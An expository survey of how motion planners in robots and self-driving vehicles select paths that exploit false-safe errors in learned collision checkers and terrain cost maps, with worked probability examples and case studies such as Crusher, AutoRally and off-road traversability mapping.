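# Documented cases of planners exploiting learned collision checkers and cost maps in robotics and driving

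## Why planners find the errors in learned safety models

A motion planner is a procedure for moving a machine from one place or pose to another without hitting anything. It compares candidate motions and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, which may represent distance, time, energy or danger. To do this, it needs a way to tell which motions are dangerous. Engineers used to write one by hand using geometry, such as the shapes of a robot arm and a table and a test for whether they overlap. Over the past two decades, many robots and self-driving cars have instead used a learned safety model, a function fitted to examples that predicts from sensor data whether a motion will cause a collision or how risky a stretch of ground is.

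The dangerous mistakes in learned safety models are false-safe errors, in which the model labels a dangerous state or motion safe or assigns it a low cost. A model can make this error rarely on test data while the robot encounters it often, because the robot executes the motion that scores best rather than a random one among those the model passes. If the model misses a wall, for example, a path straight through the wall scores well because it is shorter than every path around it. Researchers describe this as the planner exploiting the model.

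### How a planner searches

*A Survey on the Integration of Machine Learning with Sampling-based Motion Planning* (McMahon, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard motion planning problem in terms of configurations. A configuration lists one number, such as a joint angle, for each of the robot's degrees of freedom, or ways it can move. The set of all configurations forms a space in which the whole robot is a single point. Planning gets exponentially harder as the degrees of freedom increase, and methods that guarantee an answer become hard to apply beyond four or five, while many robot arms have seven.

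So planners sample configurations. A probabilistic roadmap draws random configurations, discards those that collide, and joins near neighbors by short motions. It then discards the motions that collide and runs a graph search for the lowest-cost route from start to goal. A rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) grows from the start. It repeatedly draws a random configuration, takes a small step toward it from the nearest node of the tree, and keeps the step if it is free of collisions. Some variants also rewire the tree, and their paths approach the best possible one as the number of samples grows. For a ground vehicle, the space is often a grid of cells, each with a cost, and graph search finds the route with the lowest total.

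Other planners work on whole motions at once. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws a batch of random action sequences, predicts the cost of each, keeps the few with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to those. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies a version that draws 300 sequences per batch, keeps the best 30, and runs the cycle 30 times, so each plan results from 9,000 cost predictions. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is similar but averages its samples, giving more weight to those with lower predicted costs. If the safety model is differentiable, a planner can also compute how the predicted cost changes with each action and repeatedly adjust the actions to reduce it.

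Policy training optimizes against the learned model in advance. An optimizer adjusts the weights of a network that maps situations to actions until the predicted cost is low over many simulated runs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that such a policy may never query the model again once it controls a robot, yet can retain the biases it learned from the model. Whether the optimization runs before deployment or during operation makes little difference to exploitation, so a policy trained against a learned model counts as a planner here.

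The form of a safety model's output limits how a planner can search with it. A learned collision checker returns either a yes or no for a configuration or motion, or the distance to the nearest obstacle. A cost map assigns a cost to each location. A world model predicts the state or video frame that should follow an action, and the planner computes a cost from that prediction. A yes-or-no answer has no gradient, so a planner can only use it to filter candidates. Distances and costs usually have a gradient, and an optimizer that follows it will enter regions where the model is wrong as readily as any others.

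### Why the safety model is learned at all

Speed was an early reason to use learned collision checkers. McMahon and colleagues report that collision checking often takes more computation than any other step in planning, and the most common use of learning for that step is to replace the exact checker with a trained model. Speed is now a much weaker reason where the geometry is known. In *Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning*, Thomason, Kingston and Kavraki (2023) rewrote the exact checks so that an ordinary processor tests several configurations at once, and found complete plans for a seven-joint arm in a median of 40 microseconds. In *Collision-Affording Point Trees*, Ramsey, Kingston and colleagues (2024) reduced the average time for an exact check against the points measured by a depth sensor to under 10 nanoseconds.

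Robots use learned collision checkers partly because they rarely see the whole scene. A depth camera measures only the front of a mug, so an exact check against the measured points will approve a motion that goes through the back. *Object Rearrangement Using Learned Implicit Collision Functions* (Danielczuk, Mousavian and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained on about two billion simulated collision queries to judge such partly hidden scenes. It reached 93% accuracy at about 10 microseconds per query and outperformed pipelines that reconstruct a surface before checking it. The other 7% of its answers were wrong, and the camera data doesn't contain enough information for an exact answer.

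Traversability, meaning how safely and easily a given vehicle can cross a piece of ground, depends on more than the ground's shape. Tall grass and a low wall can have the same outline in a laser scan. Examples are an easier way than rules to teach a system that the grass gives way and the wall doesn't.

A robot can use a learned collision model without being exposed to its false-safe errors if exact checks still decide whether a path is safe. *Learning-Accelerated Narrow-Phase Collision Detection via Check Ordering for Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) uses a trained model only to decide which exact checks to run first. This made one common planner about 22% faster, and a wrong prediction only slows planning a little. *A Configuration-Space Decomposition Scheme for Learning-based Collision Checking* (2019) uses a learned classifier to guide the search, but runs an exact check on every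 sample of the finished path. Both methods need an exact model, and none exists for hidden surfaces, unfamiliar ground or other people's future movements. In those cases, the robot acts on the learned model's errors.

### The selection effect

When a planner filters candidate paths with a learned collision checker and then picks the shortest, the few colliding paths that the checker misses tend to rank near the top. They can cut through an obstacle, while safe paths have to go around it. The robot executes only the top path, so a single missed collision can cause a crash.

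Suppose a planner considers 1,000 candidate paths, of which 100 collide. The checker passes 99% of the safe paths and wrongly passes 2% of the colliding ones. It therefore passes 891 safe paths and, on average, 2 colliding ones, and classifies 98.9% of the candidates correctly. If the robot picked at random from the 893 paths that passed, it would collide about 0.2% of the time.

Suppose a learned collision checker misses 2% of colliding paths, and a planner picks the shortest path that the checker accepts. The candidates include 100 colliding paths, all shorter than any safe one, and the checker's misses are independent of each other. The planner then picks a safe path only if the checker catches all 100 colliding paths, which happens with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chosen path collides about 87% of the time. Even if the miss rate falls to a twentieth of that, 0.1%, the chosen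 path still collides 9.5% of the time.

Both assumptions are extreme, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Change to the example | Chosen path collides |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87% |
| Only 50 colliding paths are shorter than the safe ones | 64% |
| Only 10 colliding paths are shorter than the safe ones | 18% |
| Length has nothing to do with collision | 0.2% |
| The checker misses colliding paths in ten separate blocks of ten | 18% |
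| The checker misses all 100 colliding paths together or none | 2% |

If length is unrelated to collision, choosing the shortest path amounts to choosing at random, and the effect vanishes. If the colliding paths are all longer than the safe ones, choosing the shortest path protects the robot. The 87% figure also assumes that the checker's misses are independent. If all 100 colliding paths run through the same thin pole, the checker misses either all of them or none, and the planner collides in 2% of problems. That is far below 87%, though still ten times the rate for a random choice. Misses can also be more evenly spread than chance would produce. A checker that lets through exactly 2 of every 100 colliding paths would leave the planner with a colliding path every time.

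Real misses fall between these cases, probably closer to the pole case than to independence, because neighboring paths give the network similar inputs. Average miss rates also hide differences between scenes. A checker that fails only on thin poles may have a miss rate of 2% across all scenes but 100% in a scene with a thin pole.

This arrangement is common in practice. Danielczuk and colleagues built a system that decides where to set down an object by sampling points in the placement zone, sorting them by height, and taking the lowest ones that the network labels collision-free. Height plays the same role here as path length in the example. Preferring low points raises the error rate only if the network wrongly passes them more often than higher ones, which seems plausible on a cluttered table, where the low points lie between other objects.

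### The optimizer's curse

Most planners compare graded costs instead of accepting or rejecting each option. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general form of the effect for such comparisons, in the context of business decisions. A decision maker who picks the option with the best noisy estimate will, on average, get a worse result than estimated, even when the estimate for each option is correct on average.

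*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof for values, and the same argument works for costs. Let A be the option with the lowest estimated cost and B the option with the lowest true cost. By definition, A's estimated cost is no higher than B's, and A's true cost is no lower than B's. The error, which is the estimated cost minus the true cost, is therefore no higher for A than for B. Noise in the estimates does not affect which option is B, so B's error averages zero. A's error must then average zero or less, which means that, on average, the planner underestimates the cost of the option it chooses or, at best, estimates it correctly.

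The underestimate grows with the number of candidates. If N candidates have the same true cost and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors, the lowest estimate is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the true cost for N = 10, about 2.5 for N = 100 and about 3.2 for N = 1,000. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) computed how far the largest of N draws lies above the mean on average, which is the same distance by symmetry. They found 2.25 standard deviations for N = 50, 3.04 for N = 500 and 3.85 for N = 10,000. The bias grows slowly, increasing by a factor of only about 2.5 as N goes from 10 to 10,000.

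The bias is largest when the options' true costs are equal. It shrinks when they differ widely, because the option chosen then tends to be the one that is truly best. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 standard deviations for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, correcting the original article's 0.22. Positively correlated errors also shrink the bias, because an error common to all the options does not affect which one is chosen.

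A small version of the curse appears in *RAP* (2022), a study of a robot that moves among pedestrians. The baseline planner estimated collision risk by sampling where the pedestrians might go, and CEM optimized the robot's path against that estimate. With fewer than 16 samples, the planner underestimated the risk, put too much weight on holding its intended speed, and did significantly worse on a cost based on time to collision. The problem in that comparison came from the small number of samples rather than the forecasting model. Too few samples made the estimate noisy, and CEM favored paths whose risk was underestimated.

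The curse by itself makes the winning cost estimate too low, but it doesn't make the winner a bad choice. If all candidates have the same true cost, the chosen one is as good as any other, and in general picking the lowest estimate still beats picking at random. The curse does harm only when errors are larger for some candidates than for others. If the model's error has a standard deviation of 1 for 500 familiar paths and 3 for 500 unfamiliar ones, then by DasGupta and colleagues' figure, the lowest estimate among the familiar paths will be about 3 units too low and the lowest among the unfamiliar paths about 9. The planner will therefore nearly always choose an unfamiliar path, whose cost the model predicts badly.

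### Search that leaves the training data

So far the list of candidates has been fixed. CEM, gradient descent and policy training all produce new candidates from the ones that scored well, and can keep going until they reach motions unlike any in the training data. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, illustrate the danger with several curves fitted to the same few points. The curves agree near the points and go wherever they like beyond them. Some of that outer region will come out wrongly cheap, and an optimizer moves toward whatever is cheap. Henaff and colleagues add that the problem corrects itself if the robot keeps gathering experience, since it visits the wrongly cheap states and the model learns what they really cost. With a fixed dataset the errors stay where they are. (Even the self-correcting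 case requires the robot to make the mistake first, which is a poor way to learn about cliffs.)

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) gives the same account for world models trained on expert demonstrations. An optimized action sequence need not resemble an expert's, and small errors accumulate as the planner uses each predicted state to predict the next. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) argues that the risk arises with any optimizer whenever the search concentrates on model errors that are rare in the data.

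In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how well one frozen world model ranked familiar action sequences and sequences found by search. The task was to get a walking robot across a simulated maze. At each of 300 saved moments, they executed eight action sequences from recorded trajectories and eight produced by up to 90 steps of gradient search, resetting the simulator to the same state each time. For the recorded sequences, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with the true ranking, and the model picked the best of the eight 27% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. For the search results, the correlation was −0.03 and the model picked the best 12% of the time, which is no better than chance. Optimism, the gap between real and predicted error, averaged 1.9 for the recorded sequences and 17.4 for the search results.

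Search was still useful, because the recorded actions, though easy to rank, had not been aimed at the goal. The actions the model picked from them ended further from the target than those it picked from the search results (an error of 30.1 against 24.3). In a separate trace over 720 moments, the first ten gradient steps reduced the real error from 25.3 to 23.0. The next eighty brought no further improvement, and the real error ended at 23.4, while optimism nearly doubled over the run. Liu and colleagues explain that predicted cost equals true cost minus optimism, so each reduction in predicted cost is part real improvement and part growth in optimism. Once the easy improvements run out, only the growth in optimism remains.

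Keeping each action within the range of the training data is not enough to stop planners from exploiting a model's errors. Tian and colleagues tried it on three simulated tasks. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, only 3% of the planned actions were outside the range before the limit was applied, and the limit left the share of spoiled plans unchanged at 16%. The planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicted wrongly.

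### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation occurs when optimization against a learned model makes its false-safe errors more common among the chosen plans than among the candidates the planner started from. It doesn't require intent, so even a sorting routine can do it. In the worked example, 0.2% of the candidates are false-safe, while the selected error rate, the share of chosen plans that are false-safe, is 87%.

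An error is ordinary if the planner's selection of a path did not help cause it. If a car fails to detect a tire lying across its lane and every candidate path runs over the tire, the model has made a false-safe error, but the planner has not exploited it, because the car would have hit the tire on any path.

An attack requires an adversary, whereas in exploitation the planner's own optimization finds the model's errors. *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners* (2020) describes an adversary who places obstacles to make the planner's cost function hard to minimize, and shows that a single obstacle in the right spot can make a planner fail. The mathematics of exploitation can be much the same, which is why Tian and colleagues call the resulting plans adversarial examples, after the doctored images that fool classifiers. The two problems need different remedies, because keeping strangers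 away from the sensors doesn't stop a planner from finding errors on its own.

Wang and colleagues list unsuitable objectives among the causes of unsafe behavior that don't require an attacker, but these too are separate from errors in the learned model. Suppose a delivery robot's objective penalizes only distance and collisions, and the robot takes a short cut across a flower bed. The model correctly predicted that the bed was passable, but the objective had no penalty for damaging flowers. If the planner would still choose the same path with a perfect model in place of the learned one, the objective is at fault.

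A planner's overestimate of its reward doesn't by itself show that it is exploiting the learned model. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested for exploitation and found no evidence that combining gradient-based and sampling-based search exploited the model more than sampling alone. Every planner overestimated its reward by about 2 units, and at the shortest planning horizon the average overestimates ranged only from 2.05 to 2.19. Much of this overestimation came from how the value estimate had been trained.

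### Four kinds of evidence

Few published cases report both of the rates in the definition, so a reader usually has to judge from something less direct. The evidence comes in four kinds, from strongest to weakest:

1. Divergence: the predicted cost falls while real outcomes get worse.
2. Harm from search: more search against a fixed model makes real outcomes worse.
3. A traced error: investigators trace a failure to a false-safe label on the chosen plan.
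4. Assertion: the authors state that the planner exploited the model and offer no measurement.

Divergence between predicted cost and actual outcomes is strong evidence that a planner is exploiting a model's errors, because ordinary error does not produce it. A merely inaccurate model guides the planner poorly from the start, and there is no reason for outcomes to improve and then decline as predicted cost falls. Tian and colleagues executed CEM's plan after every iteration on a task in which an agent has to pass through a door in a wall. The success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 64 of the 122 problems that some iteration had solved. Comparing policies can also reveal divergence, as with the driving policies that had a very low predicted cost and no successes.

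A finding that more search led to worse results doesn't include a record of predicted cost, so it could have causes other than the planner exploiting the model's errors. A longer search might, for example, use up time the robot needed to react. Holding everything but the amount of search constant rules out most of these explanations. *DriveTTO* (2026) reports evidence of this kind, in which larger pools of candidate paths led a car to drive a worse one. But more search does not always do harm. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. By the end of the search, seven had lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved earlier in it, while the other six had lost at most 8%. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) raised the benchmark scores of several driving planners by searching harder against a frozen scorer.

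When a failure is traced to a false-safe label, the cause could be exploitation or an ordinary error, since both require such a label on the plan that failed. In the worked example, a robot choosing at random among the paths the checker passed would also hit something about once in 450 attempts, and an investigator who examined that crash would find a false-safe label on the path. The case for exploitation is stronger if the wrongly passed path scored clearly better on the planner's objective than the safe alternatives, or if the report also states how often such errors occur among all the candidates.

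An assertion that a planner exploited its model may well be true. The arithmetic above makes exploitation likely in almost any system that optimizes hard against a learned model, and the engineers who watched the robot fail often know details they don't publish. But the same arithmetic also makes it easy to blame exploitation after a crash, even when a late braking command or a badly tuned weight would have led to the same result.

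## Learned cost maps for off-road vehicles, 2004 to 2026

Off-road vehicles were among the first machines to plan with learned safety models. In 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), a program in which teams taught robots to judge terrain from camera images. *How Does It Feel?* (Guaman Castro, Triest and colleagues, 2022) traces much of the later work on learned traversability to LAGR and to DARPA's Grand Challenge races. DARPA also funded Crusher, a large cross-country vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University. Crusher had to drive safely and as fast as possible between waypoints 0.2 to 2 km apart (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, *Learning for Autonomous Navigation*, 2010).

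Robots of this period measured the shape of nearby ground well but had little more than images of distant ground. In near-to-far learning, a robot stores how a patch looked from a distance, measures it on arrival, and uses the measurement as the label for the earlier view. The earlier view can also be a satellite image. Crusher's short-range system covered 20 meters and was used to train a second system that reached 60. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, point out that the long-range model is then trained with the short-range system's estimates as ground truth. If the short-range system rates a ditch as being as easy to cross as grass, the long-range model learns to do the same.

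A robot can also learn from the ground under its wheels, but then it has to hit an obstacle to identify it. Crusher's engineers set the costs by hand. Over more than three years, they made 145 changes to the structure of the cost function and over 300 to its parameters. They then replaced it with one learned from about 3 km of human driving.

### Maximum margin planning

The method behind that replacement, maximum margin planning, searches for a cost function that makes the human's path cost no more than any other path between the same two points. Each map cell *x* has a list of features *F(x)*, such as the height and density of whatever stands there. In the simplest version, the cost of a cell is a weighted sum of its features, *w·F(x)*, and the cost of a path is the sum of its cells' costs.

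Setting every weight to zero satisfies that condition, since all paths then cost nothing. The method therefore demands a margin. It subtracts a loss *L(x)* from each cell of the competing path, where *L(x)* is 1 for a cell off the human's path and 0 for a cell on it:

sum over any other path of [*w·F(x) − L(x)*] ≥ sum over the human's path of *w·F(x)*

A path that differs from the human's in 50 cells must now cost at least 50 more. There are too many paths to check one by one, but if the lowest-cost competitor on the discounted map meets the condition, all of them do. So the training program runs the planner on that map, a step known as loss augmentation, and compares the path it finds with the human's. It raises the weights of features more common on the planner's path, lowers the weights of those more common on the human's, and plans again. A penalty on large weights keeps the solution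 simple. A later version, LEARCH, allows nonlinear cost functions.

Maximum margin planning turns the selection effect into a training tool. The planner searches for a low-cost wrong route, and the program raises its cost. This helps only on ground that resembles the training maps, and it depends on the demonstrations. Silver and colleagues found that when drivers passed slightly too close to trees, the learned cost of trees stayed too low to keep the planner away from them. Letting the program shift each demonstration within a narrow corridor tripled that cost. The driver's purpose also affects what the planner learns. *Solving Real Problems on a Real System* describes a planner that learned from "stealthy" driving to prefer dense vegetation.

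### How one cheap cell can draw a whole route

Because the planner adds up cell costs, an error in one cell can redirect an entire path. Suppose a ditch crosses a field, and each grass cell has a cost of 1 and each ditch cell a cost of 200. The straight route to the goal is 40 cells long, including one ditch cell, and has a total cost of 239. A route over a bridge is 120 cells of grass and has a total cost of 120, so the planner takes the bridge. Now suppose the model is 99.99% accurate on a map of 10,000 cells, and its one error is to assign a cost of 10 to a ditch cell 20 cells to the side of the straight route. A route through that cell is 80 cells long and has a total cost of 89, so the planner crosses the ditch there instead of taking the bridge.

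How much harm a cost error does depends on where it is. Assigning a grass cell a cost of 0.5 instead of 1 lowers a route's total by half a unit, which changes hardly any routes. Wrongly assigning it 200 causes a short detour. An underestimate does harm when it opens a gap in a barrier on the map.

Real planners have some protection against errors in single cells, because a vehicle covers many cells at once. Silver and colleagues describe planners that compute the cost of each position as either a weighted sum of the costs of the cells around it or the highest of those costs. Under the second rule, one low-cost cell in the ditch does not open a path, since its neighbors still have a cost of 200. The model has to underestimate the cost of a patch about as wide as the vehicle, which learned models can easily do because neighboring cells look alike.

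### What went wrong on Crusher

*High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008) reports that Crusher drove over 300 km on learned maps. The best measurements of its failures come from the 2010 comparison of four cost functions for the onboard sensors, each tested on 295 drives between waypoints. A global planner found the long route and a local planner chose the next steering command. Three of the cost functions were learned: one with the global planner, one with the local planner, and one with the local planner after each demonstration was replaced with a maneuver the vehicle's planner could produce.

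| Cost function | Safety stops per drive | Stops in 295 drives (approx.) | Average commanded speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-tuned | 0.027 | 8 | 3.24 m/s |
| Learned with global planner | 0.054 | 16 | 3.34 m/s |
| Learned with local planner | 0.034 | 10 | 3.28 m/s |
| Local planner, adjusted demonstrations | 0.030 | 9 | 3.39 m/s |

The cost function learned with the global planner doubled the rate of safety stops, a statistically significant increase. The global planner ignored the limits on how sharply Crusher could turn, so modest obstacle costs were enough to make it reproduce the human's path. The local planner had fewer maneuvers to choose from, and the same costs were too low to keep it off obstacles. The experiment measured the harm from obstacle costs that were too low, but it varied the cost function and not the amount of search, so it doesn't show that search led the planner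 to the model's errors.

A smaller comparison tested maps made from overhead images before a drive. On one course, the highest cost that Crusher's onboard sensors assigned to ground it crossed was 100 with the learned map, 518 with a hand-tuned map and 225 with no map. The hand-tuned map may have led the vehicle onto ground it would not otherwise have crossed, but with only one run per map, the high value could also have been bad luck.

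Sofman's thesis, *Online Learning Techniques for Improving Robot Navigation in Unfamiliar Domains* (2010), reports individual failures. One vehicle, whose sensors reached about 15 meters, drove into heavy vegetation because it couldn't sense the better route, and at one point a human had to intervene. In another case, the system endangered the vehicle because it underestimated the cost of crossing a fence. This was a false-safe error, but the account doesn't give scores for the available alternatives.

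The Crusher researchers responded with novelty detection. *Anytime Online Novelty Detection for Vehicle Safeguarding* (Sofman, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) describes a detector that compares incoming sensor features with earlier examples and flags any that are unlike them. The vehicle can then avoid the place or stop and ask a person. *Anytime online novelty and change detection for mobile robots* (Sofman, Neuman and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of the approach on two outdoor robots and extends it to places that had changed since an earlier visit.

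In one run, the detector flagged the first stretch of a chain-link fence, added it to its stock of known examples, and did not flag the rest. That is reasonable if a person has confirmed that the vehicle can deal with fences, but dangerous otherwise. Sofman argued for novelty detection because robots inevitably meet unfamiliar terrain. The detector could also help when planners steer toward terrain that the model gets wrong, but Sofman's argument did not rest on that problem.

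### AutoRally and the track that wasn't there

In *Aggressive Deep Driving*, Drews, Goldfain and colleagues (2017) had AutoRally, a one-fifth-scale rally car, lap a dirt oval using one camera to find the track. A network converted each image into an overhead cost map with the lowest costs along the center of the track. MPPI, a planner that samples candidate trajectories and averages them, scored thousands of trajectories against the map. GPS positions and a surveyed map provided labels for about 300,000 training images. A second network assigned costs to the pixels of the camera image, and the software projected those costs onto the ground.

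On held-out images, the overhead network scored 0.92 and the image network 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Drews and colleagues calculated these scores only over pixels that contained track, so a network's score did not fall when it predicted track where there was none, the most dangerous error for this car.

Both networks made that error and crashed the car. Drews and colleagues traced the failure to a map that showed a left turn where the track went right. The overhead network's map still looked like a plausible track, so its appearance gave no warning. They count this plausibility as an advantage because the planner can carry on until a better image arrives.

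With the overhead network, the car completed its counterclockwise laps at all four target speeds, from 5 to 8 m/s. Going clockwise, it succeeded at 5 and 7 m/s but failed at 6 and 8, so speed alone doesn't explain the failures. With the image network, the car usually completed one to five laps before someone had to intervene, mostly because the network missed a turn and the car drove to the end of the track and stopped.

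The crash was traced to an error in the map, and the planner's search probably contributed little to it. MPPI favored trajectories along the false track, but the map also left out the real turn, so a car that picked at random among the low-cost trajectories would probably have crashed too.

### Costs learned from vibration

Natural terrain has no surveyed track to supply labels, so Guaman Castro and colleagues labeled each patch of ground that an all-terrain vehicle crossed with the strength of the vehicle's vertical vibration between 1 and 30 Hz. They trained a network to predict this value from the patch's color and height and the vehicle's speed. The measured vibration had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of how hard the ground was to cross.

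A vehicle can only record vibration where it has driven, so the data contained no examples of trees or walls. Guaman Castro and colleagues recognized that the network would have no basis for scoring such obstacles and added a simple rule that forbade anything above a set height. The rule covered the cases where mistaking an obstacle for safe ground would do the most damage.

They compared this system with one that used only a height-based map, on three courses:

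| Course length | Interventions, learned map | Interventions, height only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 m | 3 | 7 |
| 3,150 m | 6 | 9 |
| 950 m | 7 | 11 |

The safety driver took over when the vehicle missed a waypoint by more than 4 meters or was about to hit something. The counts combine the two, so they don't show how many of the learned map's 16 interventions followed from false-safe errors. In shorter tests, with five runs per map on one course and three on another, one run ended in an intervention after the vehicle avoided grass by taking an equally smooth dirt path that led the wrong way. The map had assigned that path the correct cost.

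One of Guaman Castro and colleagues' measurements shows an error that a planner could exploit. When the vehicle's speed rose from 7 to 10 m/s on the same trail, the measured cost rose from 0.084 to 0.106, but the predicted cost fell slightly, from 0.201 to 0.195. They suspect the cause was a shortage of training data at high speed. A planner that chose between these speeds by predicted cost would have chosen the faster, rougher ride. The three courses used a target speed of 3.5 m/s, so this error could not have affected the results there.

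### Pricing the bad tail

Risk-aware cost maps are meant to steer planners away from uncertain ground. The model predicts a distribution of costs for each cell, and the planner scores the cell by the high-cost end of that distribution. The value at risk is the cost that only a chosen share of outcomes, say 10%, exceed. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost within that worst share. Guaman Castro and colleagues mention two off-road systems that use CVaR, one by Cai and colleagues and one by Triest and colleagues.

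If one patch of ground always costs 3, and another costs 1 nine times out of ten and 15 the tenth time, an ordinary planner chooses the second because its average cost is lower, at 2.4. A planner that considers only the worst tenth of outcomes compares 3 with 15 and chooses the first. This should counter the selection effect, which is strongest where the model's errors vary most. But it works only if the model predicts a wider range of costs for ground it misjudges. If the model predicts a narrow range of low costs for a fence, the worst tenth of those costs is low too.

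*Learning-based Traversability Costmap for Autonomous Off-road Navigation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports large gains from labels based on value at risk. In a simulated hill scene, the robot's success rate was 100% with their method and 29% with Guaman Castro and colleagues' network retrained on the same data. In a forest scene, the rates were 97% and 70%. Each scene had eight trials, and 97% can't be a simple count out of eight, so the measure must include repeated runs or partial progress.

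These results provide little evidence about the effect of penalizing predicted tail risk. Zhu and colleagues used value at risk to convert each measured jolt into a label based on how unusual it was compared with steady driving. Their network still predicted a single number per patch, so the planner had no predicted tail to penalize. Their system also recognized types of terrain and gave the worst possible score to those the robot couldn't cross. By their account, the robot using the older network drove straight for the goal in the forest without considering obstacles, which suggests that the network ran without its height rule. The lack of that rule alone could explain much of the difference.

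### Wrongly passable ground in a forest

*Topological mapping for traversability-aware long-range navigation in off-road terrain* (Tremblay, Alhosh and colleagues, 2024) replaced the grid with a graph. The robot added a point about every meter and connected it to points within 3 meters. A network trained on human labels classified each connection as passable or impassable. A planner searched the passable connections, and a separate learned controller drove the robot from point to point. The robot explored two unfamiliar forest sites of 400 square meters each.

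The robot needed 25 interventions over 700 meters of driving. Nine happened because the network had classed impassable connections as passable. The controller caused another 11, mostly by driving the robot into small trees. In the other five, the robot endangered its GPS antenna, which stuck up out of the cameras' view.

Many other connections that the network wrongly classified as passable did no harm, largely because the labels counted a connection as passable only if a safe path to the next point lay entirely within one camera image. Often there was a safe path that the starting image didn't show, and the robot found it on the way. It probably also helped that the controller steered by fresh images and the planner recalculated the route after each point, so a wrong classification didn't commit the robot to a straight line through an obstacle.

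The nine harmful cases are traced errors, and this study came closer than most to a test for exploitation. Tremblay and colleagues later labeled the connections at both sites by hand, which gives the error rate among the candidates. A test would compare that with the error rate among the connections the robot drove, which they don't report. Their planner also had to visit every reachable part of each site, so it had less freedom to favor wrong connections than a planner looking for the best route.

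### The levee and the overcautious map

*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues, 2026) tested a map learned from satellite images, aerial laser scans and recorded vehicle tracks. The map supplied waypoints to a short-range planner that used the robot's own sensors. On four routes, the planner needed 14 interventions without the map and 2 with it. Its paths were 13.9% longer than a human driver's without the map and 5.5% longer with it.

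On one route, the short-range planner drove the robot up a levee embankment and dangerously close to the water because its sensors couldn't detect the flat ground beyond the levee. This is weak evidence of exploitation, because the planner didn't pass over a known safe route. The long-range map omitted a heap of sand that had not been there when the map's data were collected, but the robot's sensors detected the heap and the planner found a way around it.

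The learned map's own errors were mostly overcautious. It assigned too high a cost to transitional ground, such as the edge between grass and brush, and sometimes sent the robot around light woodland that a human would have driven through. Viswanath and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training examples of unusual but passable terrain. These errors lengthen routes but don't make them less safe. They can also persist, because a robot that avoids such ground never collects the experience that would correct the map.

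An offline comparison in the same study looks more like exploitation. On a rival map, OVerSeeC, which a vision-language model had produced from satellite images, the planner's paths averaged only 23% of the cost per cell of the human drivers' paths. Viswanath and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut through terrain that the humans avoided. The gap could arise if the map assigned too low a cost to the shortcuts or too high a cost to the ground the humans used. No robot drove the shortcuts, so the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

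## Collision predictors and learned driving simulators, 2017 to 2021

From about 2017, researchers trained networks to score actions as well as places, using the robot's camera image and the commands it was about to execute. Some of these networks returned only a probability of collision. Others predicted the whole scene that would follow, so researchers could train a driving policy inside the network without a car. Scoring actions gives a planner many more predictions to search through, because each image has one for every possible action sequence. The training data cover few of these sequences.

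### Raising the cost where networks disagree

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) trained small robots to avoid obstacles by letting them hit the obstacles gently. Their network took a tiny grayscale image and a sequence of commands and returned the probability of a collision within one to two seconds. The planner compared the command sequences on a fixed list, which had 190 straight flights for a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) and 49 curves for a model car. It executed the first command of the lowest-cost sequence and then planned again.

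A robot that has just started learning has seen few crashes, so the network has little basis for many of its predictions. Kahn and colleagues therefore trained several copies of it, each on a different random resample of the data, and switched off random units in each copy at every query, a technique known as dropout. The copies tend to agree where data are plentiful and to disagree where they are scarce. The planner used a cautious collision probability:

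*P = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f)*

Here *f* is the raw output of the networks, *L* is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *λ* sets the degree of caution. If the mean output is −3 and the copies agree, *P* is about 5%. If their outputs have a standard deviation of 2, *P* rises to 27% for *λ* = 1 and 73% for *λ* = 2. Kahn and colleagues measured the disagreement before applying *L* because *L* converts all strongly negative outputs to probabilities near zero, which shrinks the differences between them.

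The cost of a command sequence was this probability times the square of the speed, plus a penalty for missing a target speed. An uncertain prediction therefore made the robot slow down more than turn away.

In simulation, the drone had to fly past a pole at 0.5 m/s. Without the uncertainty term, it came close to that speed by the end of training but had high-speed crashes during training. With the term, it crashed at lower speeds, though a large *λ* slowed its learning. A real drone was then tested with a target of 1.6 m/s. A pilot took over when a crash was imminent, and each takeover counted as a collision. The drone had substantially fewer collisions with the term than without it, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach its target and ended up short of it. The car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s with the term and drove at comparable speeds, but that figure comes from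 only two repeats per setting. By the end of training, the car completed almost 70% of its runs without a collision, both with and without the term.

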